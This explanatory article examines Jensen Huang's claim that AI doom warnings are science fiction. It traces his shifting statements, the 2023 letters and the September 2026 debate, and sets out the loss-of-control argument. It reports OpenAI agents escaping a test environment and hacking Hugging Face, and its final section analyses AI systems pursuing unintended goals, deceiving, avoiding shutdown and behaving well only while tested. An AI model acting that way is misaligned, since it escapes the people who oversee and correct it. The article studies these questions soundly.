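# Jensen Huang's claim that science fiction is no help in judging the existential risk of AI

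## What Huang said, and where the words come from

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers use to train and run AI systems. On 8 January 2026 the technology podcast No Priors released a long interview with him. He complained that "very well respected people" had "painted a doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative" about AI. He said he appreciated that "many of us grew up and enjoyed science fiction", but "it's not helpful". The remark is part of a long dispute about whether AI could kill everyone or otherwise ruin humanity's future, and whether prominent people do good or harm by warning of it in public.

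An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction risk is only the risk that all humans die. If a small group or a machine permanently subjugated everyone else, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were still alive. A person's estimate of existential risk should therefore never be lower than their estimate of extinction risk, and the two are not interchangeable. A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, and the word is usually dismissive. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often state theirs without giving a date or defining doom, so two people who both say 10% may mean different things.

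Nvidia's best-known product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it for video games, but it also suits the arithmetic inside modern AI. Fortune (2026), reporting on a speech Huang gave in the same week as the podcast's release, called these chips "the picks and shovels of the AI boom" and credited them with helping to make Nvidia the world's most valuable company. Nvidia also sells software, and Huang has bet heavily on robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia generally earns more when spending on AI rises, an interest that the magazine PC Gamer pointed out in *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*, its report on the interview.

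### The conversation on No Priors

The episode, No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026), runs for 76 minutes. The hosts, Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, both invest in technology companies. They and Huang exchange Hanukkah and Christmas greetings at the start, so they probably recorded it in December 2025. Most of the conversation looks back over that year, covering jobs, Chinese AI models, energy, and the falling cost of computing. Gil brought up doom before Huang did, saying he found it odd that the people trying hardest to push AI forward were often the most pessimistic about it.

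Huang's first long answer on the subject was about "God AI", his term for a single system with a supreme command of human language, of genomes, molecules and proteins, and of physics. Guo had asked him to address the view that one model will do everything and that America must not let other countries have it. Huang replied that God AI might come some day, but on a "biblical" or "galactic" time scale. He said that no company believed it was anywhere near that, and that he saw no researcher with a reasonable ability to build it. He added that whole industries needed AI now and should not wait. He also tried to show that the idea was absurd by arguing that if God AI were coming, it would find its way around any policy, so there would be no point in having governments at all.

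Huang said God AI was very far off, not that it was impossible, and his only argument was his reading of what companies and researchers can do today. His definition also requires more than an AI system would need to be dangerous. A system could be a dangerous hacker, for instance, without a supreme command of protein chemistry, so the absence of God AI does not settle how much danger lesser systems might pose.

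Gil then drew several complaints together, saying that the public debate of 2025 had been full of extreme claims: that nobody will work again, that God AI will solve every problem, and that open source (the free release of AI models for anyone to use and adapt) must stop. Huang made his science-fiction remark in response. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* quotes him calling such talk "extremely hurtful". He then said that respected people had done damage with their end-of-the-world stories, which were not helpful to people, the industry, society or governments.

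"Helpful" refers to consequences, so someone could believe that AI has a one in ten chance of destroying humanity and still think that a particular speech about it did more harm than good. Calling the warnings science fiction does imply that they are untrue, but Huang spent little time on that in this part of the interview and moved almost at once to the people who give the warnings and their possible motives.

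Huang said that many officials are not comfortable with the technology, and that "PhDs of this and CEOs of that" come to them with visions of catastrophe. He said one had to ask what these people intended and, according to PC Gamer, wondered aloud whether they wanted regulations that would "suffocate startups". Gil asked whether this was regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it should restrain. Huang said that capture was the concern, though he could not guess what they had in mind. He was more certain that companies should not ask governments to regulate other companies. He called the intentions of those who do "deeply conflicted", since chief executives speak for their own firms. He named nobody, but TechSpot, a technology news site, took him to be referring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

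Huang also argued that faster progress had made AI safer, a point most press reports left out. Two years earlier, people had talked of slowing the industry down, but it had sped up, and he said this had improved models' reasoning and "grounding", the tying of their answers to checkable facts. "The first part of safety is performance", he said. He compared AI to a car, which is safe first of all because it works as advertised; the worry that a driver might use it as a missile comes after that. He also expected the falling cost of AI to help, because cheap AI would let millions of AI systems watch over any one of them. This safety argument deserves to be considered separately from his remark about science fiction. The car comparison is its weak point, because making a product work as advertised addresses accidents and faults but not deliberate misuse or misalignment, in which an AI system pursues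 aims that its makers or users did not intend, and may do so very competently.

When the subject came up again about half an hour later, one of the hosts quoted a friend's saying that doomers sound smart at dinner parties while optimists drive humanity forward. According to TechSpot, Huang counted "the battle of narratives" among his main takeaways from 2025, and he now said it was "too simplistic" to treat everything the doomers say as irrelevant. "A lot of very sensible things are being said," he said. He considered it equally simplistic to dismiss optimists as naive. But when "90% of the messaging" is about doom, he said, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", as well as more useful and more productive.

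Huang offered no count to support the 90%, and it is best read as a figure of speech, but his argument was more definite. By his account, fear keeps money away, money pays for better technology, and better technology makes AI safe, so the people who warn about AI are making it more dangerous. A little earlier, while discussing energy, he had played down the effect of such warnings. He said doomer messages lead to policy that may affect the industry "in some way", but "there's nothing more powerful than demand." If demand is that strong, it is harder to see how such warnings could keep investment away from AI.

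### How an interview became a quote of the day

Within days of the remark, Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), posted on 11 January, passed on a report by Business Insider. The report included Huang's admission that neither side should be dismissed completely. An Nvidia spokesperson had declined to tell Business Insider more about what Huang said.

Five months later, the words circulated again in a shorter form. The technology site TechRadar runs a series of quotations from well-known people in the industry, and its *Opinion archive* (2026) lists Huang's under 6 June. The article, *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*, names No Priors as the source but does not date the interview, so a reader in June could easily have mistaken a remark from the winter for a comment on that week's news.

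The headline puts the quotation in inverted commas, followed by a dash and TechRadar's own phrase, "on quantifying the existential risks posed by AI". Neighbouring entries in TechRadar's *QOTD* series follow the same formula. A quotation from the designer Jony Ive is tagged "wisdom on the power of simplicity", and one from Google's co-founder Larry Page is tagged "comments on the scale of ambition". The tag on Huang's quotation is misleading because he was not talking about quantifying anything. He gave no probability in the exchange about doomers, and neither host asked him for one.

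Keumars Afifi-Sabet, who wrote the article, made a second addition in the text. He summarised Huang as thinking that people greatly exaggerate the danger because twentieth-century science fiction has coloured their fears. On the podcast, Huang used "science fiction" as a label for a kind of story about the future and granted that many people grew up enjoying the genre, but he did not trace anyone's fears to particular books or films. A warning's resemblance to a film plot is a weak objection to it, since real events sometimes resemble film plots too. The separate claim that people believe the warning because of the films is about where their beliefs came from, and checking it means looking at the arguments they actually give.

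The June article also left out both of Huang's qualifications, "too simplistic" and "sensible things". Without them, he seems to see no merit in the warnings. That is quite different from what he said in January, though closer to what he said later in 2026.

### The open letter of 2023 was two letters

As background, TechRadar cited a 2023 open letter that warned AI could lead to human extinction and ranked the danger alongside nuclear war. It listed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the signatories and called Huang a notable absentee. TechRadar's description conflates two documents, which different organisations published about two months apart with different demands.

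The earlier one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and official tracking of large concentrations of computing power, which in practice means large numbers of chips like Nvidia's. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", but the letter's text does not mention extinction or nuclear war. A week later in Fortune, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

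The document that mentions extinction is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not propose a pause, a law or a regulator. The Center, a non-profit, kept it short so that people who found such worries hard to voice could sign something. It was published on 30 May 2023 and had more than 350 signatories, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Gates both signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to the release, nobody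 from Meta's leadership had signed.

So TechRadar described the extinction statement and named two of its real signatories, but added Musk from the pause letter. Musk is not in the press release or among the names the Center displays with the statement. Neither is Huang, so TechRadar seems right that he didn't sign. Journalists distinguished the two documents at the time. Meyer's Fortune article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023), for example, explained how the new text differed from the one Musk had signed. A few people signed both, such as Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI.

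The slip is small, but different parts of Huang's complaint fit different letters. His talk of people who wanted to slow the industry down fits the pause letter, which demanded that. His "end of the world narrative" and his picture of PhDs and CEOs fit the extinction statement, which both professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed. Yet that statement asked for nothing that could suffocate a startup. Anyone who treats the two as one letter will wrongly conclude that executives such as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were demanding a halt when they signed the Center's statement in May 2023.

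### The claims in Huang's case

Huang's case contains four claims. The first is that the warnings are fiction, stories about a God AI that nobody knows how to build. The second is that the probability of catastrophe is negligible. He made this claim in July 2026, not on No Priors, when he told a reporter for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". The third is that the warnings do damage by frightening investors and pushing officials towards bad rules. The fourth is that the people who warn have interests of their own.

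These claims can be true or false separately. An executive may profit from a correct warning, and a correct warning may still scare off money that would have paid for safety research. Proof that every chief executive who speaks of extinction is protecting a business would be a good reason to look for evidence from people with no business to protect, but it would not make extinction less likely. A high probability of extinction would not excuse a careless warning or show that the laws people propose in response are good.

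## How his position changed from 2025 to late 2026

Huang sometimes gives a probability of AI catastrophe, sometimes says that the people who warn of it have no evidence, and sometimes says that their warnings do harm. Moving between these claims can make him seem to have changed his mind when he hasn't. His language did harden between 2025 and late 2026, though some of his practical views on safety moved the other way.

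### From Arthur C. Clarke to "complete nonsense"

Huang objected to science fiction well before the No Priors interview. In his biography of Huang, *The Thinking Machine* (2025), the journalist Stephen Witt describes asking him about the dangers of AI. Witt played him an old recording of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who predicted that machines would one day out-think people. Huang lost his temper and told Witt that he had not read Clarke's books, and that Nvidia was a serious company doing serious work. He gave no probability and did not engage with Clarke's prediction. The outburst shows how much he disliked the comparison, but it is little evidence of how dangerous he thought AI was.

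He was calmer with the podcaster Joe Rogan in early December 2025. As Ticong reported in *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan* (2025), Huang called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely", which leaves some room for doubt. He also said he was not sure where AI would ultimately lead and didn't think anybody really knew.

Huang also told Rogan that AI developers were all advancing at about the same pace, each "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", so no single system could break away and dominate the rest. He said powerful AI systems would also check one another, much as cybersecurity teams share news of an attack before it spreads. These arguments address the fear that one system will outrun all the others, but they are less reassuring if many similar systems have the same fault or cooperate instead of keeping watch on one another.

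On No Priors a month later, Huang spoke mostly about the effect of warnings and conceded that doomers said some sensible things. By spring he was harsher. In late April 2026 he gave an interview to the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology and national security think tank. According to *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026), he called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of all entry-level jobs. He accepted that the people giving such warnings were trying to help, but said that some chief executives develop a "God complex" and think they know everything.

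Huang's evidence in that interview was about jobs. He estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in a few years, and he argued that frightening graduates away from software engineering would leave the country short of engineers. If he is right, that counts against forecasts of mass unemployment, but it has little bearing on whether people could lose control of an AI system. Huang often rejects both predictions together, though his evidence usually concerns only unemployment.

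He explained himself at greater length in May, when the CNBC anchor Becky Quick interviewed him at the Milken Institute's conference in California. According to the institute's transcript, *Leading in the Age of AI*, he declined the label of AI "boomer" and called himself a pragmatist. He said it was the industry's job to make AI safe, because only the industry knew how, but admitted it had "a lot of technology yet to invent" before it could. He compared the task to making an aeroplane safe with back-up systems and many kinds of sensor.

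Quick objected that an aeroplane can't decide to fly itself into the ground. Huang replied that guardrails, the limits developers place on what a model will do, had improved a great deal in two years. He said engineers can't foresee every malfunction, so they have to release a product and then fix what goes wrong. Car and aircraft makers did learn from fatal crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so trial and error is a poor answer to that warning.

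Quick then said that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI ending human existence at 20 to 30%, and asked whether Hinton was wrong that there was any chance at all or only wrong about the percentage. Huang chose neither answer, saying instead that Hinton was wrong to overlook all the smart people working to prevent such an outcome. He added that ten times as many people were working on making AI safe and useful as on making it smarter.

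This is a better argument than calling the warnings fiction, since a forecast of a danger will be too high if it ignores what people do to avert it. It also implies that the danger needs preventing. But it doesn't produce a number, and Huang gave no source for his ratio of ten to one.

At Milken, he made another argument from evidence. He said that AI "has no consciousness" and that the industry knows how it works, because otherwise nobody could keep improving it. But improving something doesn't require knowing how it works. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and a developer can train a more capable model without being able to explain how it reaches a given answer. A system also doesn't need to be conscious to do harm. Huang told Quick that his greatest concern was that "science fiction stories" would make Americans too afraid of AI to use it.

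In an interview on 23 July he went further. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* quotes him as calling both the idea that AI was "going to be the end of humanity" and the prediction that it would destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives before acting on "science fiction", and said scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger.

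Taken strictly, Huang was denying that AI will end humanity, and most of the people he was answering say only that it might. But he described their vision of the future as "just not true" and did not allow for even a small chance of it. He was now dismissing a danger he had called very unlikely when he spoke with Rogan seven months earlier.

### The September 2026 dispute

In September several people inside the leading AI companies said publicly that the danger was real and close. Shortly before, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

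Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. In a statement reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and expressed more fear in private.

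Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, added that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that senior staff tend to be the most worried.

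Coxon gave a date about four years away but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for a period running to about 2036. Both were talking about extinction, but Marks's wording also includes other existential catastrophes. The staff were well placed to know what their colleagues feared and what unreleased models could do, so their statements are good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic was sincere and widespread, but weaker evidence that it was correct. Hubinger's short reply did not explain how he had reached his figure.

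Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei and others, joined them within two days. Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. This could happen without killing everyone, so Christiano's warning was broader than Hubinger's. He gave no numerical estimate of the risk.

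On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei thought the OpenAI incident could have been far worse. He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

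Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and called on other companies to do the same. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek some coordination with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." By the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI faced an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow down, as reported in TechSpot's *Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026).

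The essay was hard to dismiss as a story about God AI, because its botnet scenario was a larger version of something OpenAI's agents had already done, and people would be able to check the prediction within a year. Amodei could still be wrong about how quickly agents would improve.

### Huang's replies

Huang answered on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay came out. The investors behind the All-In podcast host the summit, and one of them, Chamath Palihapitiya, had already attacked the essay. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reported the interview the same day, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, also places it on the Monday.

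Partway through, President Donald Trump called, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He added that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly including China. "We're not going to let that happen, sir," Huang replied.

None of the English-language reports quotes Huang himself using the word "hoax". But PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* quotes him telling Trump, "you saw through all of that", and takes this as agreement that the doomers were perpetrating a hoax. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), also describes him as agreeing with the president. Huang plainly sided with Trump against the warnings, even if he left the accusation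 of fraud to Trump.

Away from the call, Huang was more careful. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science". He advised AI companies to pause or slow down if their own leaders felt things were "out of control". He also thought the panic had created a false choice between moving fast and being safe.

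In *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*, a detailed Chinese account, 龙 (2026) adds that Huang thought that the safety parts of Amodei's essay deserved to be taken seriously but that its forecasts lacked a scientific basis. He said the published odds of extinction were made up. As evidence of such forecasters' poor record, he listed predictions that he said had failed, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years and that the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

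According to the same account, Huang also defended recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He said that people had turned the term into a weapon to suggest a process spiralling out of control, when it was a set of sensible engineering methods. He thought a company could do it internally, as long as it evaluated and tested the product before release. But the Hugging Face hack happened during testing, and a check before release can't stop a system that escapes before the check is finished.

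Huang spoke the next day at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. On Friday 18 September CBS News released an excerpt from an interview with its correspondent Jo Ling Kent, and broadcast the rest that Sunday. In the interview he denied that AI would end the world by 2030 and gave the probability as 0%, which is his best-known number. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, also quotes him calling the warnings "irresponsible" and concluding that the people behind them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons".

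Some coverage omitted the year from Huang's claim. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026), Fortune's summary of an earlier article, reports him saying that there is a 0% chance of AI doomsday. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports a 0% chance that AI will end the world by 2030. The year matters because Coxon had warned about the end of the decade, and Huang's answer covers the same period. His answer does not contradict Hubinger, since someone could accept that AI will not kill everyone by 2030 and still put the chance of it happening by 2036 above 10%.

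Huang gave his longest reply in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, recorded at Nvidia's headquarters and released on 23 September. Klein described Hinton's estimate as a 10% chance that AI destroys society, a different outcome from the one Quick had asked Huang about in May. Huang called the figure "not grounded on science" and said he would tell Hinton it was irresponsible to say such things. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026).

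Huang and Hinton disagree less than they seem to about how reliable Hinton's estimate is. Scribner notes that Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because nobody has enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. Hinton still thinks a rough guess is worth giving, while Huang thinks people will mistake a famous scientist's guess for a finding and be frightened by it. Huang told Klein that such a guess might put young people off going to college.

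In the same interview, Huang made some of his firmest statements in favour of safety. Dina (2026) reports in *Don't ship the product* that he said the Hugging Face incident had exposed two engineering problems. The first was containment, which requires testers to seal agents off properly from the outside world. The second was alignment, which Huang described as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He said that a company should not ship a product that is not ready, and that if laboratories claimed they had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" because "the cost to humanity, the damage is too great".

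Klein cited a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI labs, who wrote that competition put each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang disagreed, saying that nobody was forcing the companies to release untested products. He also said it was new to him for chief executives to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules in order to slow down. He supported the letter's call for independent safety auditors but was less enthusiastic about new rules in general, saying that "we have lots of laws and regulations" and that these should be applied.

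Five days later, Nvidia released software and hardware for confining AI agents and stopping any that exceed their authority. An Nvidia vice president said the system could have prevented the Hugging Face breach if developers had been using it. In the press release, Huang wrote that society would realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety".

### Did he contradict himself?

On 19 September, when only an excerpt of the CBS interview was out, Dina (2026) argued in The Next Web article *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang had changed his position. Dina wrote that weeks earlier Huang had told companies to pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control, and had said only that the predictions lacked a scientific basis. Now he put the risk at zero and wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, "irrespective of anyone else". Dina misdated the earlier remarks,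 which came from the All-In interview on 14 September, four days before the CBS excerpt. The shorter gap would make a contradiction more striking, if there is one.

Huang's position on speed probably didn't change. He told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and that it could not compromise safety. This fits with what he had said at All-In, where he advised a pause only for a company that felt it had lost control. Dina thought that advice was close to what the pacing proposals ask for, but Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, including companies that felt fully in control. Huang left the decision to each company. If the laboratory employees are right about competition, a company in trouble would have strong reasons not to admit it, and Huang's rule would seldom take effect.

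Dina's complaint about the number is stronger. Huang criticizes other people's evidence as "not grounded in science", but his "0%" is itself a forecast. If nobody has the science to support a figure of 10%, it is hard to see what science supports zero. Limiting the claim to the next four years helps him somewhat, because it needs less support than a claim about all time, but an exact zero still leaves no room for error.

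Huang's view of the probability changed most before September, from "extremely unlikely" in December 2025 to "complete nonsense" in July 2026, and he attached no date to the second phrase. He also came to think worse of the people giving the warnings. In January he called chief executives who lobby for rules "deeply conflicted" but said he could not guess what they had in mind, and in May he still credited those who warn with "good intentions". In September he told CBS that they must have ulterior reasons, though he said he did not know what those were.

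Other parts of his case hardly changed. He told Rogan, No Priors and Quick that better technology is safer, and at a G20 event in September he was still comparing AI to the car. He said throughout that frightening people does harm, and he kept citing the radiologists whom AI was supposed to replace.

He seems to have contradicted himself on one factual point. In May he reassured Quick that ten times as many people worked on making AI safe and useful as on making it smarter. In September he told Klein that most laboratories put about 80% of their effort into capability, while Nvidia put about 80% into verification, and that he expected the laboratories' balance to flip. The May figure counted people across the field and the September one described effort inside the laboratories, so they are not quite comparable. But it is hard to believe both, and his answer to Hinton's estimate depended on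 the May figure.

His reasons for reassurance also changed. In January he had said God AI was so far off that it belonged to a "galactic" time scale. At All-In, when the hosts asked whether artificial general intelligence had arrived, he said he thought it had, and that AI was already superintelligent in narrow fields such as driving. He was using these terms loosely, and a superhuman driver is nothing like God AI. Even so, he now talked less about how distant powerful AI was and more about whether engineers could contain it.

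## Whether the case for existential risk rests on fiction

When Huang calls warnings about AI "science fiction", he could mean that the idea came from novels and films, or that only they support it. The idea does have a literary history, and several of the scientists who developed it mentioned stories, but they also gave reasons that can be judged without the stories.

### From Samuel Butler to Vernor Vinge

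Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* is a satire about a country whose people destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and come to rule them. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in a 1951 lecture. Muehlhauser (2012), a timeline of such ideas, quotes him as saying that machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing mentioned Butler only to show what this outcome might look like, and his reasons for expecting it were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other.

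Turing gave another warning that year without using a story. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him asking where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Turing thought that even if people could keep it subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used more fiction than Turing did. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine could do only what its maker had put into it. His counterexample was a real checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games and could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20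 hours of play.

Wiener was mainly worried about speed. People control a machine by watching what it does and stepping in, so a machine that acts faster than they can follow may do damage before they know anything is wrong. He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes back. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

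Besides the tales, Wiener gave two examples that involve no magic. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. If the scoring did not match what the country really wanted, a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games could win on points in a war the country did not survive. Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". The two examples support that conclusion just as well without the tales.

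I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in a 1965 paper that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

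Good credited novelists with noticing something, but his own argument derives a consequence from a definition. The argument is weakest on the pace of progress, which could stay slow even with better designers if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Good also got the date wrong, since he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

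Vernor Vinge fits Huang's description best, because he was both a mathematician and a science-fiction novelist. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage but left out the sentences about science fiction. He predicted from the steady improvement of computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. To explain why confining such an intelligence would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One minute for the jailers would give the prisoner nearly two years to plan an escape.

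According to Vinge, the forecast had disrupted science fiction. Writers who tried to extrapolate carefully from real technology could once set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead. Now they ran into an "opaque wall across the future", because they could not describe what minds greater than their own would do.

The links to fiction are real, but they don't settle whether the idea is true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read an H. G. Wells novel that featured atomic bombs, and a year later he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that made such bombs possible. The novel was not evidence for or against a chain reaction working. An idea's origin matters more when a person has no other reason to believe it. Someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* ought to stop worrying once they remember that it was made to entertain.

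### The argument without a story

The modern argument has four premises. Developers will build very capable systems that pursue goals. Training will not determine those goals precisely. Resources and continued operation are useful for most goals. People will find it hard to correct a system more capable than they are. If all four are true, people could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending it.

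For this argument, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions for the outcome they lead to and finds another way when something blocks it. It doesn't need feelings or consciousness. The best support for this premise is that companies already sell AI agents that work this way, because customers want tasks finished without supervising every step. People disagree about how far this will go. An agent that completes a limited task and stops is much less worrying than one that pursues an aim for months, and sceptics doubt that AI systems will become more capable than people who have AI tools.

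The premise about training starts from the fact that developers adjust a vast number of values inside a model until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing out its goals. The measure may not match what they want. For example, an agent trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

Even a perfect measure would not be enough, because it only tests behaviour during training. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims to win their approval will act alike as long as helping is the best way to win approval, but differently once flattery or deception works better. Critics reply that current language models usually understand what people mean, unlike the literal-minded magic in Wiener's tales. That makes crude misunderstandings less likely, but a system can understand what people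 want and still aim at something else. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models do this, and they also have to consider whether models picked up the behaviour from stories in their training data.

The premise about resources is the most theoretical. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it over the next few years. They argued that systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek money and computing power, which help with almost any goal. Such systems would also have reason to avoid being switched off, because they couldn't pursue their goals if they were.

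Suppose a system's only goal is to complete a task, and there is a 5% chance that people will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 95% of the time. If it could disable the switch at no risk, it would always succeed, so it would have a reason to disable it whatever the task was. But if the attempt carried a 10% risk of people noticing and shutting it down, it would succeed only 90% of the time and would do better to leave the switch alone. The incentive therefore depends on how well the system can evade people, so good behaviour from a weak system is limited evidence of what it would do once it was more capable.

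The calculation also gives a different result if the system gives enough weight to remaining under human control. Developers try to train their models to do that, which is the main objection to the premise. A claim about "most goals" covers every goal a system could have, whereas developers aim for a small, carefully chosen set. Whether they succeed depends on the premise about training, so the two premises are less independent than they look.

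This part of the argument also differs most from the films. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI, but within a few years the institute turned to studying the dangers. It described the "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. It considered indifference a more plausible danger than malice, because an AI system might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive.

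A capable AI system could be hard to correct, partly because of its speed, as Wiener argued, and partly because it would be hard to confine, as Vinge argued. It might also recognise a test and behave well until the test was over. But people have real advantages. They own the hardware, they can examine a model's internal workings, and they can use other AI systems to monitor it, as Huang proposes. How much these advantages help depends on whether people can understand what they find inside the model and whether the monitoring systems are trustworthy.

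Loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction. A system that people could no longer correct might have no reason to preserve what they need to survive, or it might leave them enough to live on. The four premises therefore support a warning about loss of control better than a warning that everyone will die. They also don't establish a probability, although the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to estimate one for each step of a similar argument.

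### How stories can distort a judgment

Huang's complaint is stronger as a point about psychology than about history. People knew stories about machines taking over long before anyone had built a capable AI system. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, was already connecting the fear of computers with Frankenstein's monster, the sorcerer's apprentice and the androids in science-fiction magazines. The premises above leave a good deal to judgment, and there are no past AI takeovers to check that judgment against. If films have made a takeover feel familiar, even sincere experts may overestimate its probability without noticing why.

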